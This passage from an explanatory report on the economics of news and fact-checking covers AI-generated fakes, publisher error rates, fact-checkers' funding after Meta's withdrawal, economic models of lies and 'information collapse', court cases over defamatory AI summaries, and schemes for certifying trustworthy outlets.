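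AI makes such papers easier to write, and reviewers miss some obvious signs of it. In January 2026, the detection company GPTZero reported about a hundred invented citations in roughly fifty papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had accepted the previous year, about 1% of the total. GPTZero sells software for finding such errors, but anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. An invented citation doesn't make a paper's results wrong, but it does show that neither the authors nor the reviewers looked the reference up.

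The website arXiv, where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, now relies on journals and conferences to check some submissions. Its volunteer moderators screen submissions but do not review them in depth. On October 31, 2025, its computer science section announced that it would accept review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers, which argue for a point of view, only with proof that a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. The rule does not apply to ordinary research papers. The moderators said they were receiving hundreds of review articles a month, that AI had made these quick to write, and that most were little more than annotated lists of papers.

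arXiv's rule is sensible if moderators cannot read everything, because confirming an acceptance is much faster than assessing a long survey. But it makes arXiv part of a trust cascade, in which it relies on checks that journals and conferences may not have done well. A paper mill that has already deceived a journal will have the proof of acceptance that arXiv requires, while an honest researcher with a good survey may have to wait months for it. The invented citations at NeurIPS suggest that acceptance by a respected conference does not guarantee even simple checks.

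### Are failures rare?

Publishers reply that such failures are a tiny share of what they publish and that they correct them openly. A source at *Business Insider* told The Daily Beast that the site publishes around 70,000 articles a year. The 38 withdrawn essays appeared over about 17 months, or roughly one article in 2,600. Academic publishers can make a similar argument, because even in 2022 journals retracted only about one paper in 500.

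But these figures include only the failures that somebody found, as a share of everything the publisher produced. The technology site CNET shows how much both choices matter. In late 2022 it used an AI tool to draft 77 short articles on personal finance, about 1% of its output at the time. After critics pointed out errors in one of them, CNET checked them all and corrected 41. That is about 0.5% of everything it published in the period, but 53% of the articles written with the tool. Most of the corrections were minor, but CNET would have missed most of the errors if it had waited for readers to complain.

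The claim about open correction is only partly true as well. The *Sun-Times* and *The New York Times* explained what had gone wrong, while *Business Insider* replaced dozens of essays with a sentence saying that they "didn't meet" its standards. Many ordinary errors never get a correction. Maier (2007), in *Setting the Record Straight*, asked the sources of stories in ten American newspapers to check those stories for mistakes. They reported factual errors in 1,220 stories, of which the papers had corrected 23, or less than 2%. Many of the errors were small, and some sources may have been wrong, but a newspaper's published corrections are a poor guide to how many mistakes it makes.

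A random audit would be a much better test. An outside checker could pick articles at random, telephone the people quoted, confirm that the authors exist, and publish the results. If 300 articles contained no fabrications, the auditor could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. Confirming that it was below one in 2,600 would take about 7,800 articles with no fabrications, which no publisher is likely to pay for. Auditing the riskiest material separately would therefore make sense, such as work by new freelance writers, bought-in supplements and articles drafted by AI. Those categories produced most of the failures described here, and a low average for the whole publication could easily hide a high rate in any of them.

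An audit of published articles misses the fakes that editors stopped. A publisher could test its editors by having someone send them invented pitches and counting how many they accept, much as companies test their staff with fake scam emails. This would show how well the editors check pitches, even if real impostors were rare.

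## Who pays for checking

An audit that involved telephoning the people quoted in 7,800 articles would mostly benefit readers who never heard about it, so it would be hard to find anyone to pay for it. Other kinds of checking have the same problem to some degree. Publishers partly solve it by selling checked work together with things that people want to buy. Fact-checkers mostly give their work away and seek funding from sources other than readers.

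### Selling a newspaper and giving away a fact-check

Newspaper buyers pay for football results and a crossword as well as a report on flood defences, and advertisers pay to reach them. The picture desk doesn't need customers of its own, because sales of the whole paper cover its wages. All news has the problem that people who read an expensive investigation tell their friends what it found, and the friends pay nothing. *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, 2025) calls the mixture of news and advertising "a peculiar, but workable, solution" to this problem.

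A fact-check of the flood picture is harder to sell. Say it costs £300, and 50,000 people who saw the picture would each gain about 2p from knowing the truth. Their total gain would be £1,000, so the check is worth making. But none of them would pay £300 for it, and collecting 2p from each would probably cost more than it brought in. A paywall would also keep out the people who most need the article, since someone who believes the picture has no reason to pay to learn that it is fake. This is probably why 96.4% of the organisations in IFCN's survey for 2025 had no paywall on any of their fact-checks.

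### How newspapers came to profit from facts

Early in the eighteenth century, newspapers had small audiences and few advertisers. Subscribers paid nearly the full cost of the paper, the equivalent of several thousand dollars a year, according to The Cairo Review's *Death of the Newsroom?*. American papers later became much cheaper, but most openly supported a political party. Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin (2006) found in *The Rise of the Fourth Estate* that only 11% of daily papers in large American cities called themselves independent in 1870, compared with 62% by 1920.

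Their explanation is mainly commercial. A newspaper that slants its news may earn favours from politicians, but it loses readers who want the facts. Imagine that a party offers a paper $5,000 a year to bury its scandals, and that burying them would drive away a tenth of the readers, each of whom brings in $1 of profit a year. A paper with 20,000 readers would lose $2,000, so it would take the money. A paper with 100,000 readers would lose $10,000, so it would refuse. Cheaper printing has a similar effect because it leaves more profit on each copy. If the smaller paper made $3 per reader, it would lose $6,000 by burying the scandals, so it would refuse too.

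In America, the average price of a year's newspapers fell by more than half between 1880 and 1920, after adjusting for inflation. Circulation in large cities rose from about one daily copy for every five residents in 1870 to three for every five in 1920. Independent papers' share of circulation grew fastest in the cities whose populations grew most.

Readers got more facts as a result. When the Crédit Mobilier bribery scandal broke in the early 1870s, many Republican papers left out early reports that could hurt their party. Some papers still suppressed stories during the Teapot Dome scandal of the 1920s, but by then most city residents could read about the scandal in an independent paper.

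This history suggests, but does not prove, that a large, profitable readership encourages honest reporting. American politics also changed in those fifty years, and a paper could call itself independent while remaining biased. A stricter definition, which excludes papers that called themselves "independent-Republican" or "independent-Democratic", puts the independent share in 1920 at only 40%.

Generative AI is unlikely to repeat the effect of cheap printing. Printing became cheaper for careful and careless papers alike. AI mainly reduces the cost of writing, which is a small part of the cost of a careful report but nearly all the cost of an invented one. AI can also shrink a newspaper's audience, because search engines and chatbots can pass on the paper's facts without sending readers to the paper.

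### Fewer visits from Google

Google now answers many searches with an AI-written summary. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* cites research in which people clicked through to a website on 8% of searches with a summary and 15% of searches without one. They clicked a link inside the summary 1% of the time. Some of the gap may exist because Google writes summaries for questions that a few sentences can answer. But Google Search also sent publishers 40% fewer visits than a year earlier, according to data from the analytics company Chartbeat reported in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026).

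Total traffic has also fallen. *Top US news sites lost 32% of traffic since 2024* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) summarises an analysis in which the 50 largest American news sites had 37% fewer visits than in July 2024. Only 0.4% of visits came from generative AI tools, so chatbots are not replacing the readers who used to come from Google. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) gives figures for top American news sites that imply a 30% fall between November 2024 and August 2026.

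These comparisons probably exaggerate the effect of AI, because traffic would have fallen anyway after the events of 2024. In July a gunman shot at Donald Trump and President Biden withdrew from the election, which took place in November. *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives a larger figure from DMG Media, the owner of the *Daily Mail*, which told Britain's competition authority that click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89% in 2025. That figure is a worst case, and the company has an interest in what the regulator decides.

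The losses also depend on where a publisher's readers come from. If visits from Google fall by 40%, a site that gets 20% of its traffic from Google loses 8% of its visits, while one that gets 70% from Google loses 28%. Southern reports that direct visits to publishers' sites have grown. Well-known newspapers are therefore better protected, and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* experiment suggests that worry about fakes may help them keep subscribers. A careful but little-known new publisher has to rely more on search, so AI summaries make it harder for it to earn a reputation.

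### Fact-checkers after Meta's withdrawal

Meta was an unusually suitable customer for fact-checkers. Under one contract, their labels could reach everyone on Facebook who saw a rated post, so Meta could buy a check on behalf of millions of people who would never have bought it themselves. But an organisation with one large customer is in financial trouble if that customer leaves.

Meta announced on January 7, 2025 that it would end its American fact-checking programme, as the Associated Press' *Meta says it will follow X, replace fact-checking with community notes* (2025) reported. It began testing user-written notes that March. About three weeks later, it published the first notes and closed the programme, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). The IFCN's director, Angie Drobnic Holan, predicted in a KQED report that there would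 be fewer fact-checks and fewer people making them.

The figures since then mostly support Holan's prediction. In IFCN's survey, 38.3% of organisations cut full-time staff in 2025 and 23.4% added some. Meta supplied 34.3% of organisations' income on average, down from 45.5% in 2024, and TikTok's share fell from 11.9% to 5.1%. Grants were the largest source, at 46.2%. They were no safer than platform money, because the American government's aid agency, USAID, closed in 2025 and its media funding ended.

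Of the organisations, 22.6% called their finances sustainable, 67.2% said they were vulnerable and 8.8% said they were in crisis. More than half depended on one source for at least half their revenue. Readers don't pay, so a larger audience doesn't necessarily bring in more money. In the same year, 62% of organisations gained audience and 45.3% lost revenue.

The Duke Reporters' Lab, a journalism research centre, counted more than 30 fact-checking projects that stopped publishing in 2025 and only 10 that started. According to Ryan's 2026 census, this was the first year in which closures outnumbered openings three to one. The number of projects in the United States fell from 65 to 61. *The Washington Post* dropped its Fact Checker column after almost 20 years, when its editor, Glenn Kessler, took a buyout. Logically Facts, based in Ireland, closed after losing its income from Meta and TikTok.

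Despite the contraction, there are still nearly 440 fact-checking projects, up from about 180 at the end of 2016. Some American local newsrooms have joined Gigafact, a scheme in which they publish short yes-or-no answers to factual questions. The number of projects is only a rough guide to how much checking gets done, since a column by one reporter counts the same as a large organisation.

Meta could do more damage by closing its programme elsewhere. In September 2026 it said it hoped that user-written notes would eventually replace fact-checkers in 16 Latin American countries. It gave no date, and fact-checkers there continue to work as before during its test of the notes. Bell (2026), in *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*, took the announcement as a sign that Meta's work with fact-checkers could end. In IFCN's survey, 85 organisations answered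 a question about Meta's share of their revenue, and 37.7% of them said it was more than half. Those organisations, about 32 in all, were nearly a quarter of everyone surveyed, and few of them could easily replace the money.

### Would anyone buy private checks?

Some companies already pay for other people's checking. A newspaper that subscribes to a news agency is partly buying the agency's assurance that its pictures are genuine. Indicator, a publication about online deception, lets anyone read the main finding of its study of Meta's notes, but only paying members get the full article, the method and the spreadsheet of posts. That works because researchers and companies may need the data for their own work, while most readers need only the finding.

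Fact-checkers can also work for clients. The Mongolian Fact-Checking Center, whose main source of income was Meta, has worked with the police on online scams and with private companies. Its founder called the police project a success but said that keeping the organisation going had been a huge challenge (Francisco, 2026, *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts*). Scams are a promising market because a bank or an online shop loses money when people fall for fraudsters who copy its name.

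Clients will pay only for answers that matter to them, though. An insurer with customers on the flooded high street might spend £300 to find out whether the picture is real, but it has little reason to tell the town. A company trading on the information might prefer that nobody else knew. And there may be nobody with money who wants to know whether a rumour about a children's vaccine is true. In Neal Stephenson's novel *Fall* (2019), people who can afford it pay editors to filter what reaches them. The interviewer in Marketplace's *Is social media tearing us apart?* (2019) describes one of the novel's themes as good information becoming "the province of the rich".

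Ordinary readers show only limited interest in paying for accuracy. In *Do People Demand Fact-Checked News?*, Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2021) offered American Democrats a newsletter about an economic relief plan and told some of them that it was fact-checked. When the stories came from a source on their own side, fact-checking made people think the newsletter was more accurate but hardly changed overall demand, because demand fell among people with strong political views and rose among more moderate people.

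In an earlier experiment by Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2019), people who came to think an outlet was more likely to make false claims did not want it any less. This is more troubling for trusted publishers, because it gives reason to doubt that careless publishers lose most of their readers when they are exposed. It also conflicts with the survey in which 63% of Americans said they had abandoned an outlet over fake news. People also read news for entertainment or to hear from their own side, and a fact-check may spoil both.

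Banks, insurers, researchers and newsrooms would probably pay for private checking. That income could keep some fact-checkers in business and support skills they also use on public work, but it would not fund many of the checks that matter most to people who can't afford them.

### When lies pay

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet model a news market in which producers compete for readers' time and lies are cheaper to make than true reports. Producers earn advertising revenue in proportion to the time people spend with them. Some readers spot and ignore every lie, while the rest cannot tell lies from truth.

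Let *w* be the share of readers who can spot lies, and let *t* be the cost of a lie as a fraction of the cost of a true report. The values that informed and uninformed readers put on new information are *v*ᵢ and *v*ᵤ. Producers publish nothing but the truth if

[*w* × *v*ᵢ / ((1 − *w*) × *v*ᵤ)] × [*t* / (1 − *t*)] > 1.

If both groups value news equally, this simplifies to *w* + *t* > 1, or *t* > 1 − *w*. A true report earns money from all readers, while a lie earns money only from the share, 1 − *w*, who believe it. When half of readers can spot lies, a lie earns half as much as a true report, so it isn't worth making if it costs 60% as much. If AI cuts that cost to 30%, some producers start to lie. To stop them, the share of readers who can spot lies would have to rise from 50% to more than 70%.

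The model also gives the share of lies among new items. With the settings Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet use for their graphs, this share is 1 − *X*² whenever *X*, the left-hand side of the condition, is below 1.

| Readers who can spot lies (*w*) | Relative cost of a lie (*t*) | *X* | Lies among new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6 | 1.50 | None |
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.43 | 82% |
| 60% | 0.3 | 0.64 | 59% |
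| 65% | 0.3 | 0.80 | 37% |
| 75% | 0.3 | 1.29 | None |

Lies never completely replace true reports in these examples, because true reports become more profitable as they get scarcer. When there are fewer true reports, informed readers spend more time on each one.

Fact-checkers help more people spot lies. The table suggests that a small improvement can do a lot of good near the threshold where lying stops being worthwhile. If 65% of readers can already spot lies, raising that share by about five percentage points removes the incentive to lie. But no individual reader or producer has enough reason to pay for that improvement, so Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet expect too little fact-checking without public intervention.

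Separately, AI summaries in the model reduce the share of reading time that goes directly to producers, and therefore the money available for new reporting. New reporting relies on old reporting, as when a journalist covering a flood looks up what the council promised after the last one. If the stock of true information shrinks too far, adding to it becomes so expensive that producers eventually stop. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet call this "information collapse".

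Their graphs show how suddenly the stock of true information could collapse. In the example, there are no lies, and AI and other intermediaries start with 20% of reading time. If their share rises to 40%, the stock settles about a fifth lower. If it passes roughly 50%, the stock eventually falls to zero. These numbers come from settings chosen to draw a clear graph, so they are not a forecast. But they show that a modest first loss would be poor evidence that later losses will also be modest.

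More accurate AI could make this worse. People still visit newspapers partly because chatbots make mistakes, and they would have less reason to if chatbots made none. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet accept that AI also helps people find and use information, which could outweigh the loss of reporting. Their model doesn't determine which effect is larger.

### What the model leaves out

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet leave reputation out of the model to keep the mathematics simple, so producers never lose a reader's future trust. They say that adding reputation might be an important extension. They also leave out subscriptions. With both omissions, the model describes an anonymous website funded by advertising better than a newspaper with loyal subscribers.

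Reputation works like an extra cost of lying. If half of readers can spot lies, producers will give up lying only when a lie costs them more than 50% as much as a true report. If AI has cut the cost of producing a lie to 30% of the cost of a true report, the expected loss of future income has to exceed the remaining 20%. It easily could for a newspaper with a healthy profit margin and a fair chance of being exposed, but for a website registered yesterday, the expected loss is close to zero. Cheap lies may therefore become much more common on the open web while careful newspapers go on much as before.

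A subscriber pays the same whether they visit the site ten times a month or thirty, so AI summaries don't immediately reduce the publisher's income. But a subscriber who gets most of a newspaper's facts from a chatbot may eventually cancel.

The economist Wei Li (2025), in *Discussion of “The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem”*, raises further problems with the model, which assumes that a fixed share of readers can spot lies without effort. In reality, people decide whether checking is worth the time, and AI can change that decision by making checks easier or by giving wrong answers. Liars can also use AI to target people who are likely to believe a particular story, including some who would normally spot a lie. Li also notes that nobody has fitted the model to real data, so it is unclear how large any of its effects are or which matters most.

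Zhang and Zhang use different assumptions and reach a similar conclusion. In their model, AI can replace people in making low-quality content but can only assist them in high-quality work. Cheaper AI therefore lowers the cost of low-quality content more than that of high-quality content. Three things then go wrong: producers of low-quality content ignore the harm they do, platforms profit from promoting that content, and readers do too little checking.

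Zhang and Zhang also ran a simulation with 100 producers and 300 consumers. Low-quality content took 57% of attention when AI was expensive and 95% when it was cheap. Making it easier for consumers to check content reduced that share from 77% to 61%, but total welfare rose by less than 2%. The size of these effects depends on parameters that they chose rather than estimated from real markets, so the simulation mainly shows that their argument is consistent.

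### Paying for news and paying for truth

Many publishers want AI companies to pay for the reporting that chatbots use, and some companies do. OpenAI has a deal with News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal* (Gioino, 2026, *Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz warns AI’s hunger for internet comments could degrade…*). Google is testing licences and payments. Amazon and the internet company Cloudflare let publishers charge AI companies for copying their pages. In February 2026, Microsoft announced a marketplace that pays publishers according to how much AI answers use their work. Its first partners included the Associated Press and Condé Nast.

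Paying outlets by use requires a rule for dividing the money, because many of them report the same facts. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* compares three rules. Suppose an AI answer about the flood rumour combines two equally valuable facts. Twenty newspapers reported that the street was dry, and a twenty-first found out who made the picture.

- **Equal shares.** The twenty papers split half the money, so each gets 2.5%. The twenty-first gets 50%.
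- **First to publish.** Whichever of the twenty reported the dry street first gets 50%, the other nineteen get nothing, and the twenty-first paper again gets 50%.
- **Hardest to replace.** If the answer is worthless without both facts, the twenty-first paper gets about 95%, because any of the other twenty could have supplied the first fact.

The researchers tested the rules on answers to 1,974 search queries about the Iran war. Established outlets with large reporting staffs would get 42% of the money under equal shares and 46% to 50% if it went to whoever published first. The second rule does more to reward original reporting, but it favours a few large outlets over smaller ones. It also rewards speed, so a newspaper that spends an hour calling the town hall to check a story could lose the whole payment to one that published without checking.

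None of the three rules depends on whether a report is true. The researchers consider this less serious than it sounds, because invented news is a tiny part of what people read. That may change if payments become large, since anyone can generate a thousand articles full of invented claims that no other outlet has. Equal shares would reward such articles especially well, because no other outlet would share the money.

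In Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model, if AI companies pay all producers for lost visits, producers publish more lies and more true reports, but the proportion of lies stays the same because both earn more. Payments improve the mix only if they go mainly to producers who tell the truth. Li therefore suggests giving outlets that have passed some form of validation a share of AI companies' revenue, clear credit for their work and more traffic. Other outlets would face legal liability for deception, and platforms would limit the spread of claims that no one can verify.

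Li also mentions that Canada's Online News Act and Article 15 of the EU's Copyright Directive already require platforms to pay publishers. Zhang and Zhang propose a tax on low-quality content, compulsory provenance records and a legal duty on platforms to consider users' interests. In theory, a tax would directly raise the cost of careless material, but tax officials would have to decide which articles were low-quality, and a government could easily misuse that power.

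Payments from AI companies have so far barely helped fact-checkers. Only 2.9% of the organisations in IFCN's survey had a formal agreement with an AI company in 2025, down from 5% the year before. Jacobson reports that Holan said at the network's 2026 conference that AI summaries were undercutting fact-checkers' business models. Fact-checkers bargain from a weak position because most want their work to spread as widely as possible. An organisation that blocked AI companies until they paid would leave chatbots with less evidence against the rumours it had investigated.

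A contract for new work might suit AI companies and fact-checkers better than a licence for old articles. An AI company could pay fact-checkers to investigate claims that many users ask about and that its chatbot cannot settle, on condition that they publish the results for everyone. Competitors could then use the results without paying, so several companies could share the cost through a common fund. Multi-year contracts from the fund would also give fact-checkers some protection against suddenly losing a customer, as many did with Meta.

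## Who decides which publishers and checkers are trustworthy

Li's proposal to give validated outlets a share of AI companies' revenue requires somebody to validate them, and somebody would also have to choose which fact-checkers a common fund pays. Courts judge publishers only after a false report has harmed someone. Rating companies, standards bodies, fact-checkers' networks and platforms try to identify careful organisations beforehand.

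### What publishers answer for in court

Nobody has grounds to sue for defamation over the flood picture as it stands, because the picture accuses no one. But if the caption also claimed that a named engineer had flooded the town by opening the wrong sluice gate, a newspaper that printed it would be legally responsible for the claim. This would be true even if the newspaper had copied the caption from a stranger's post, since repeating a defamatory claim generally counts as making it.

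In the United States, the engineer would have to prove that the newspaper was at fault. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* lists the traditional forms of fault: knowledge that a statement is false, reckless disregard for the truth, and negligence. A private person usually has to prove only negligence, so the engineer could win by showing that a reasonable editor would have called the water company. The newspaper's best evidence would be notes of its calls.

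Politicians and other public figures who sue for defamation must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or was reckless about its truth, and American law rewards checking much less in these cases. The Supreme Court held in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) that failing to investigate is not reckless in itself. The publisher must have had serious doubts about the story. An editor who makes no calls may never develop doubts, but one who calls and hears a convincing denial has created evidence for the plaintiff. Courts partly correct for this by treating deliberate avoidance of the truth as reckless.

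English law protects careful publishers more directly. Under the Defamation Act 2013, a publisher can defend a false statement on a matter of public interest if it reasonably believed that publishing it was in the public interest. Judges look at what the publisher did, such as how it checked its sources and whether it asked the accused person for comment. A newspaper that rang the engineer, the water company and the town hall might keep this defence even if its sources turned out to be wrong.

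But using the defence can cost far more than a story earns, so a rich claimant can sometimes get an accurate article withdrawn just by threatening to sue. Fact-checkers face the same threat because they publish verdicts on named people. A 2024 EU directive lets judges dismiss such claims early if they are manifestly unfounded and the case has a cross-border element.

### Platforms and AI answers

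If the engineer asked Facebook to remove the post and it refused, she generally could not sue Facebook for defamation in the United States. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields platforms from most claims over what their users write. The EU's Digital Services Act gives weaker protection. A platform loses its immunity if it knows about illegal content and doesn't act quickly, although it has no general duty to look for it. Neither law does much about the original flood picture, because inventing a flood is not usually illegal.

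Courts are still working out how to treat falsehoods written by a platform's own AI. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* explains that for two decades, German courts held search engines responsible only after someone notified them of an obvious violation. In LG München I (2026), a judgment of May 28, the Munich regional court declined to apply that rule to the AI summaries above Google's search results. It ordered Google to stop associating a company with fraud or dubious business practices, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2026), the court reasoned that the summary was a new account containing assertions found nowhere in the pages it cited, so Google was responsible for it as its own statement.

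A court in Aachen reached a similar result on different legal grounds. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case of a doctor whose name was typed into Google's AI Mode with the German word for suspension from duties. The answers included another professor's criminal conviction and employment disputes. The doctor notified Google the same day, and Google replied that it would take no action. The court banned the false answers and held Google responsible as an "interferer", a category in which responsibility ordinarily depends on notice. Under the Munich reasoning, Google is responsible as soon as the answer appears. Both courts ruled in urgent proceedings, and higher courts may disagree.

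American courts have settled less. Section 230 protects companies from liability for information that someone else provides, so it may not cover text a company's own model writes. Volokh and Bambauer say in *Can AI Libel You?* that it does not protect AI-generated content. Baughman agrees in *Defamation by chatbot*, though her firm represents the activist Robby Starbuck, who is suing Google. Starbuck says Google's former chatbot Bard spread false accusations of sexual assault against him. On July 24, 2026, a Delaware judge allowed the case to proceed under ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions about AI for later, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

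Customers cancelled contracts with Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, after Google's AI summary wrongly said that the state's attorney general had sued it for deceptive practices. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that the company is suing for more than $100 million and that a federal court sent the case back to state court in January 2026.

Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes a defamation case against OpenAI. ChatGPT had told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement in a lawsuit to which he was not a party. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because it had warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the answer. The court also took account of OpenAI's efforts to reduce mistakes. If other courts treat taking care to avoid errors as a defence, AI companies will have a legal reason to rely on publishers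 and fact-checkers who can show how they know something.

### When liability makes gatekeepers careful

In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the law professor Reinier Kraakman asked when the law should make one party responsible for preventing another's wrongdoing, as when an accountant has to refuse to approve false accounts. He set out four conditions:

1. Penalties for the wrongdoers themselves do not deter enough of them.
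2. Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to step in.
3. Gatekeepers can prevent the wrongdoing reliably, even though wrongdoers would like to go around them.
4. The law can get gatekeepers to detect wrongdoing at a reasonable cost.

The first condition clearly holds for the flood picture, because few victims could find an anonymous forger, let alone collect damages. The second holds in part, because reputation already gives newspapers some reason to check.

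The third condition limits how much suing newspapers can clean up social media, because a forger whose picture a newspaper rejects can post it elsewhere. Liability for publishers therefore does more to make them trustworthy than to reduce the number of fakes in circulation. Platforms could stop many more fakes, but they do badly on the fourth condition because they would have to judge millions of posts a day, each of which earns them almost nothing.

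Liability can stop newspapers from publishing accurate stories. Suppose a newspaper earns £1,000 from a story and loses £50,000 if the story is false, however careful the newspaper was. It will publish only if it is more than 98% sure. It would drop a story that was 95% likely to be true, because the expected loss of £2,500 exceeds the £1,000 gain. If it dropped a hundred such stories, readers would miss about 95 accurate ones and avoid about five false ones.

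Now suppose that a £300 check finds the false stories, and that having made the check protects the newspaper in court if a false one slips through. The newspaper can check all 100 stories, publish the 95 that are true and make an average profit of £650 per story checked. The care defence therefore gives it a reason to check stories it would otherwise have left unpublished.

The same defence would not help a platform much. If a post earns the platform a tenth of a penny, a human check isn't worth making, and the platform gains by deleting the post if there is more than a one-in-50-million chance that it will cost £50,000. Even under a rule that applies only after a complaint, a politician who complains about an accurate post may well get it removed, because the platform has so little to gain from defending it. Kraakman's conditions therefore favour liability for publishers, with a defence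 for those who took care, and much narrower duties for platforms.

Companies that provide AI answers fall somewhere between wrongdoers and gatekeepers. Under the Munich reasoning, Google is a wrongdoer, not a gatekeeper, because it wrote the false statement itself. But nobody could check every answer by hand before it appears. An AI company facing heavy damages might refuse to answer questions about named people, which would also hide accurate reporting about them.

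### Four ways to certify trust

Courts review only a tiny fraction of what publishers print, and most readers need guidance before a court could rule. The table compares the main schemes that try to provide that guidance.

| Scheme | Who judges | Main criteria | Who pays | How to contest a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Its own journalists | Nine criteria on accuracy and openness | Companies and individuals who use the ratings | Reply to NewsGuard, which can revise the score |
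| Journalism Trust Initiative | Outside auditors | Editorial procedures, ownership, corrections | Usually the outlet | Complain or appeal to the auditor |
| Accreditation of fact-checkers | Independent assessors and a network's board | Method, fairness, openness about money | Applicants and the network's funders | Respond to the assessment or apply again |
| Article 18 | The platform, which can consult a regulator | Independence, oversight, human control of AI content | The platform bears most of the cost | Platform complaint, then mediation or an outside dispute body |

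NewsGuard gives each criterion a fixed number of points, so its priorities are easy to inspect. Avoiding repeated false content is worth 22 points out of 100, and gathering information responsibly is worth 18. A site that failed only the first would score 78, and one that failed only these two would score 60, the lowest passing score. Sites that publish many falsehoods usually fail other criteria as well, but a passing score does not guarantee accuracy. An accurate site that hid its owner, editors and writers would lose 17.5 points and still pass.

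The Journalism Trust Initiative, which Reporters Without Borders started, judges outlets by their procedures rather than their articles' content. An outlet answers a long questionnaire about how it works, publishes the answers and can then hire an auditor to confirm them. Because the audit covers procedures, an auditor can't easily punish an outlet for its opinions, but a publication with excellent written rules could pass and then ignore them, just as *Wired* skipped its usual fact-check when it printed a freelance feature.

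Fact-checkers submit to similar assessments. The IFCN reviews its signatories against its code, and the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) has its members assessed before they join and every two years after that.

Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, in force since August 2025, gives recognised media organisations a legal advantage. An outlet can declare to a very large platform that it discloses its owners, is independent of governments and parties, answers to a regulator or a recognised self-regulatory body, and keeps any AI-generated content under human control. The platform decides whether to accept the declaration. If it does, it must normally give the outlet its reasons and 24 hours to reply before suspending the outlet or making its content less visible for breaking the platform's rules.

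That delay protects an honest newspaper from a platform's mistakes, but it could also let the newspaper's own mistakes spread. If a recognised paper posted the fake flood picture, the platform might have to wait a day before demoting it, and the picture could get most of its views by then. The rule has exceptions for illegal content and for some measures against serious risks, and a platform may shorten the deadline in a crisis.

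A certificate that anyone can buy is worse than none. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for selling the blue tick, which had once shown that the company had verified the account owner's identity.

### American pressure on raters and researchers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, demanded NewsGuard's records in May 2025. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that the demand covered NewsGuard's methods, journalistic materials and communications, and that the company handed over more than 41,000 pages before asking the FTC to withdraw the demand. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had earlier accused NewsGuard of leading advertising boycotts against conservative media and treating left-leaning outlets leniently.

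NewsGuard (2026) answered in its petition that many major left-leaning outlets score lower than comparable right-leaning ones, and that Fox News, for example, scores higher than MSNBC. A few selected comparisons cannot rule out bias in thousands of ratings, but they count against the claim that NewsGuard rates major left-leaning outlets leniently.

The FTC's action against advertising agencies may matter more, because agencies decide where much of the money for online news goes. *Nebraska Joins FTC and Coalition of States to Restore Competition* (Nebraska Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that the largest agencies colluded from 2018 on a shared "Brand Safety Floor". According to the FTC, all six big agencies are now under orders that restrict such agreements. The April 2026 settlement also bars three of them from directing advertising money based on their views of the "veracity of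 news reporting" or of journalistic standards, unless an advertiser explicitly asks them to.

The government has a reasonable point about collusion. If one agency wrongly shuns an honest site, the site can look for advertisers elsewhere, but if all six follow the same list, it has few other places to look. The agencies settled, however, so no trial has tested the allegation. The orders also do more than break up a common list. They limit how a single agency, acting on its own judgment, can use a rating it finds useful.

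NewsGuard sued in February 2026, arguing that the FTC was punishing it for its journalism. The FTC dropped the demand for records in April, saying the settlement had made it unnecessary. A judge refused to block the FTC's measures while the case continued, because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, and NewsGuard appealed. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that appeal judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about that harm at a hearing in October. Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors conservative media, has had more success so far. According to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2025), an appeals court kept in place an order that protects it from a similar FTC demand.

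In May 2025 the State Department announced visa restrictions on foreigners "responsible for, or complicit in" censoring Americans, in the words of a memo quoted by the Knight Institute. PolitiFact names five people the department has sanctioned, including the former European commissioner Thierry Breton and Clare Melford, a co-founder of the Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites for advertisers. The Knight Institute's *Technology Researchers Challenge Trump Policy Threatening Deportation* notes that a December 2025 cable reportedly extended the policy to fact-checkers.

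A federal judge, James Boasberg, suspended the policy on July 14, 2026, while a lawsuit by a coalition of researchers continues. Knight Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), a page by the coalition's lawyers, says that the two sides are still arguing over what the order covers. The policy affected more than the five people it named. Boasberg's opinion, which Techdirt's *Rubio Wanted To Ban ‘Censors’ From Entering The US* (2026) quotes, describes a researcher who stopped travelling abroad for fear of being refused re-entry, and another who said she had censored her own writing.

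### Voluntary promises in Europe

The EU's disinformation code includes commitments for platforms to work with fact-checkers across the EU, pay them fairly and give users third-party indicators of a source's reliability. In July 2025 the code became part of the system for enforcing the Digital Services Act, so auditors now examine whether the largest platforms keep the commitments they have signed.

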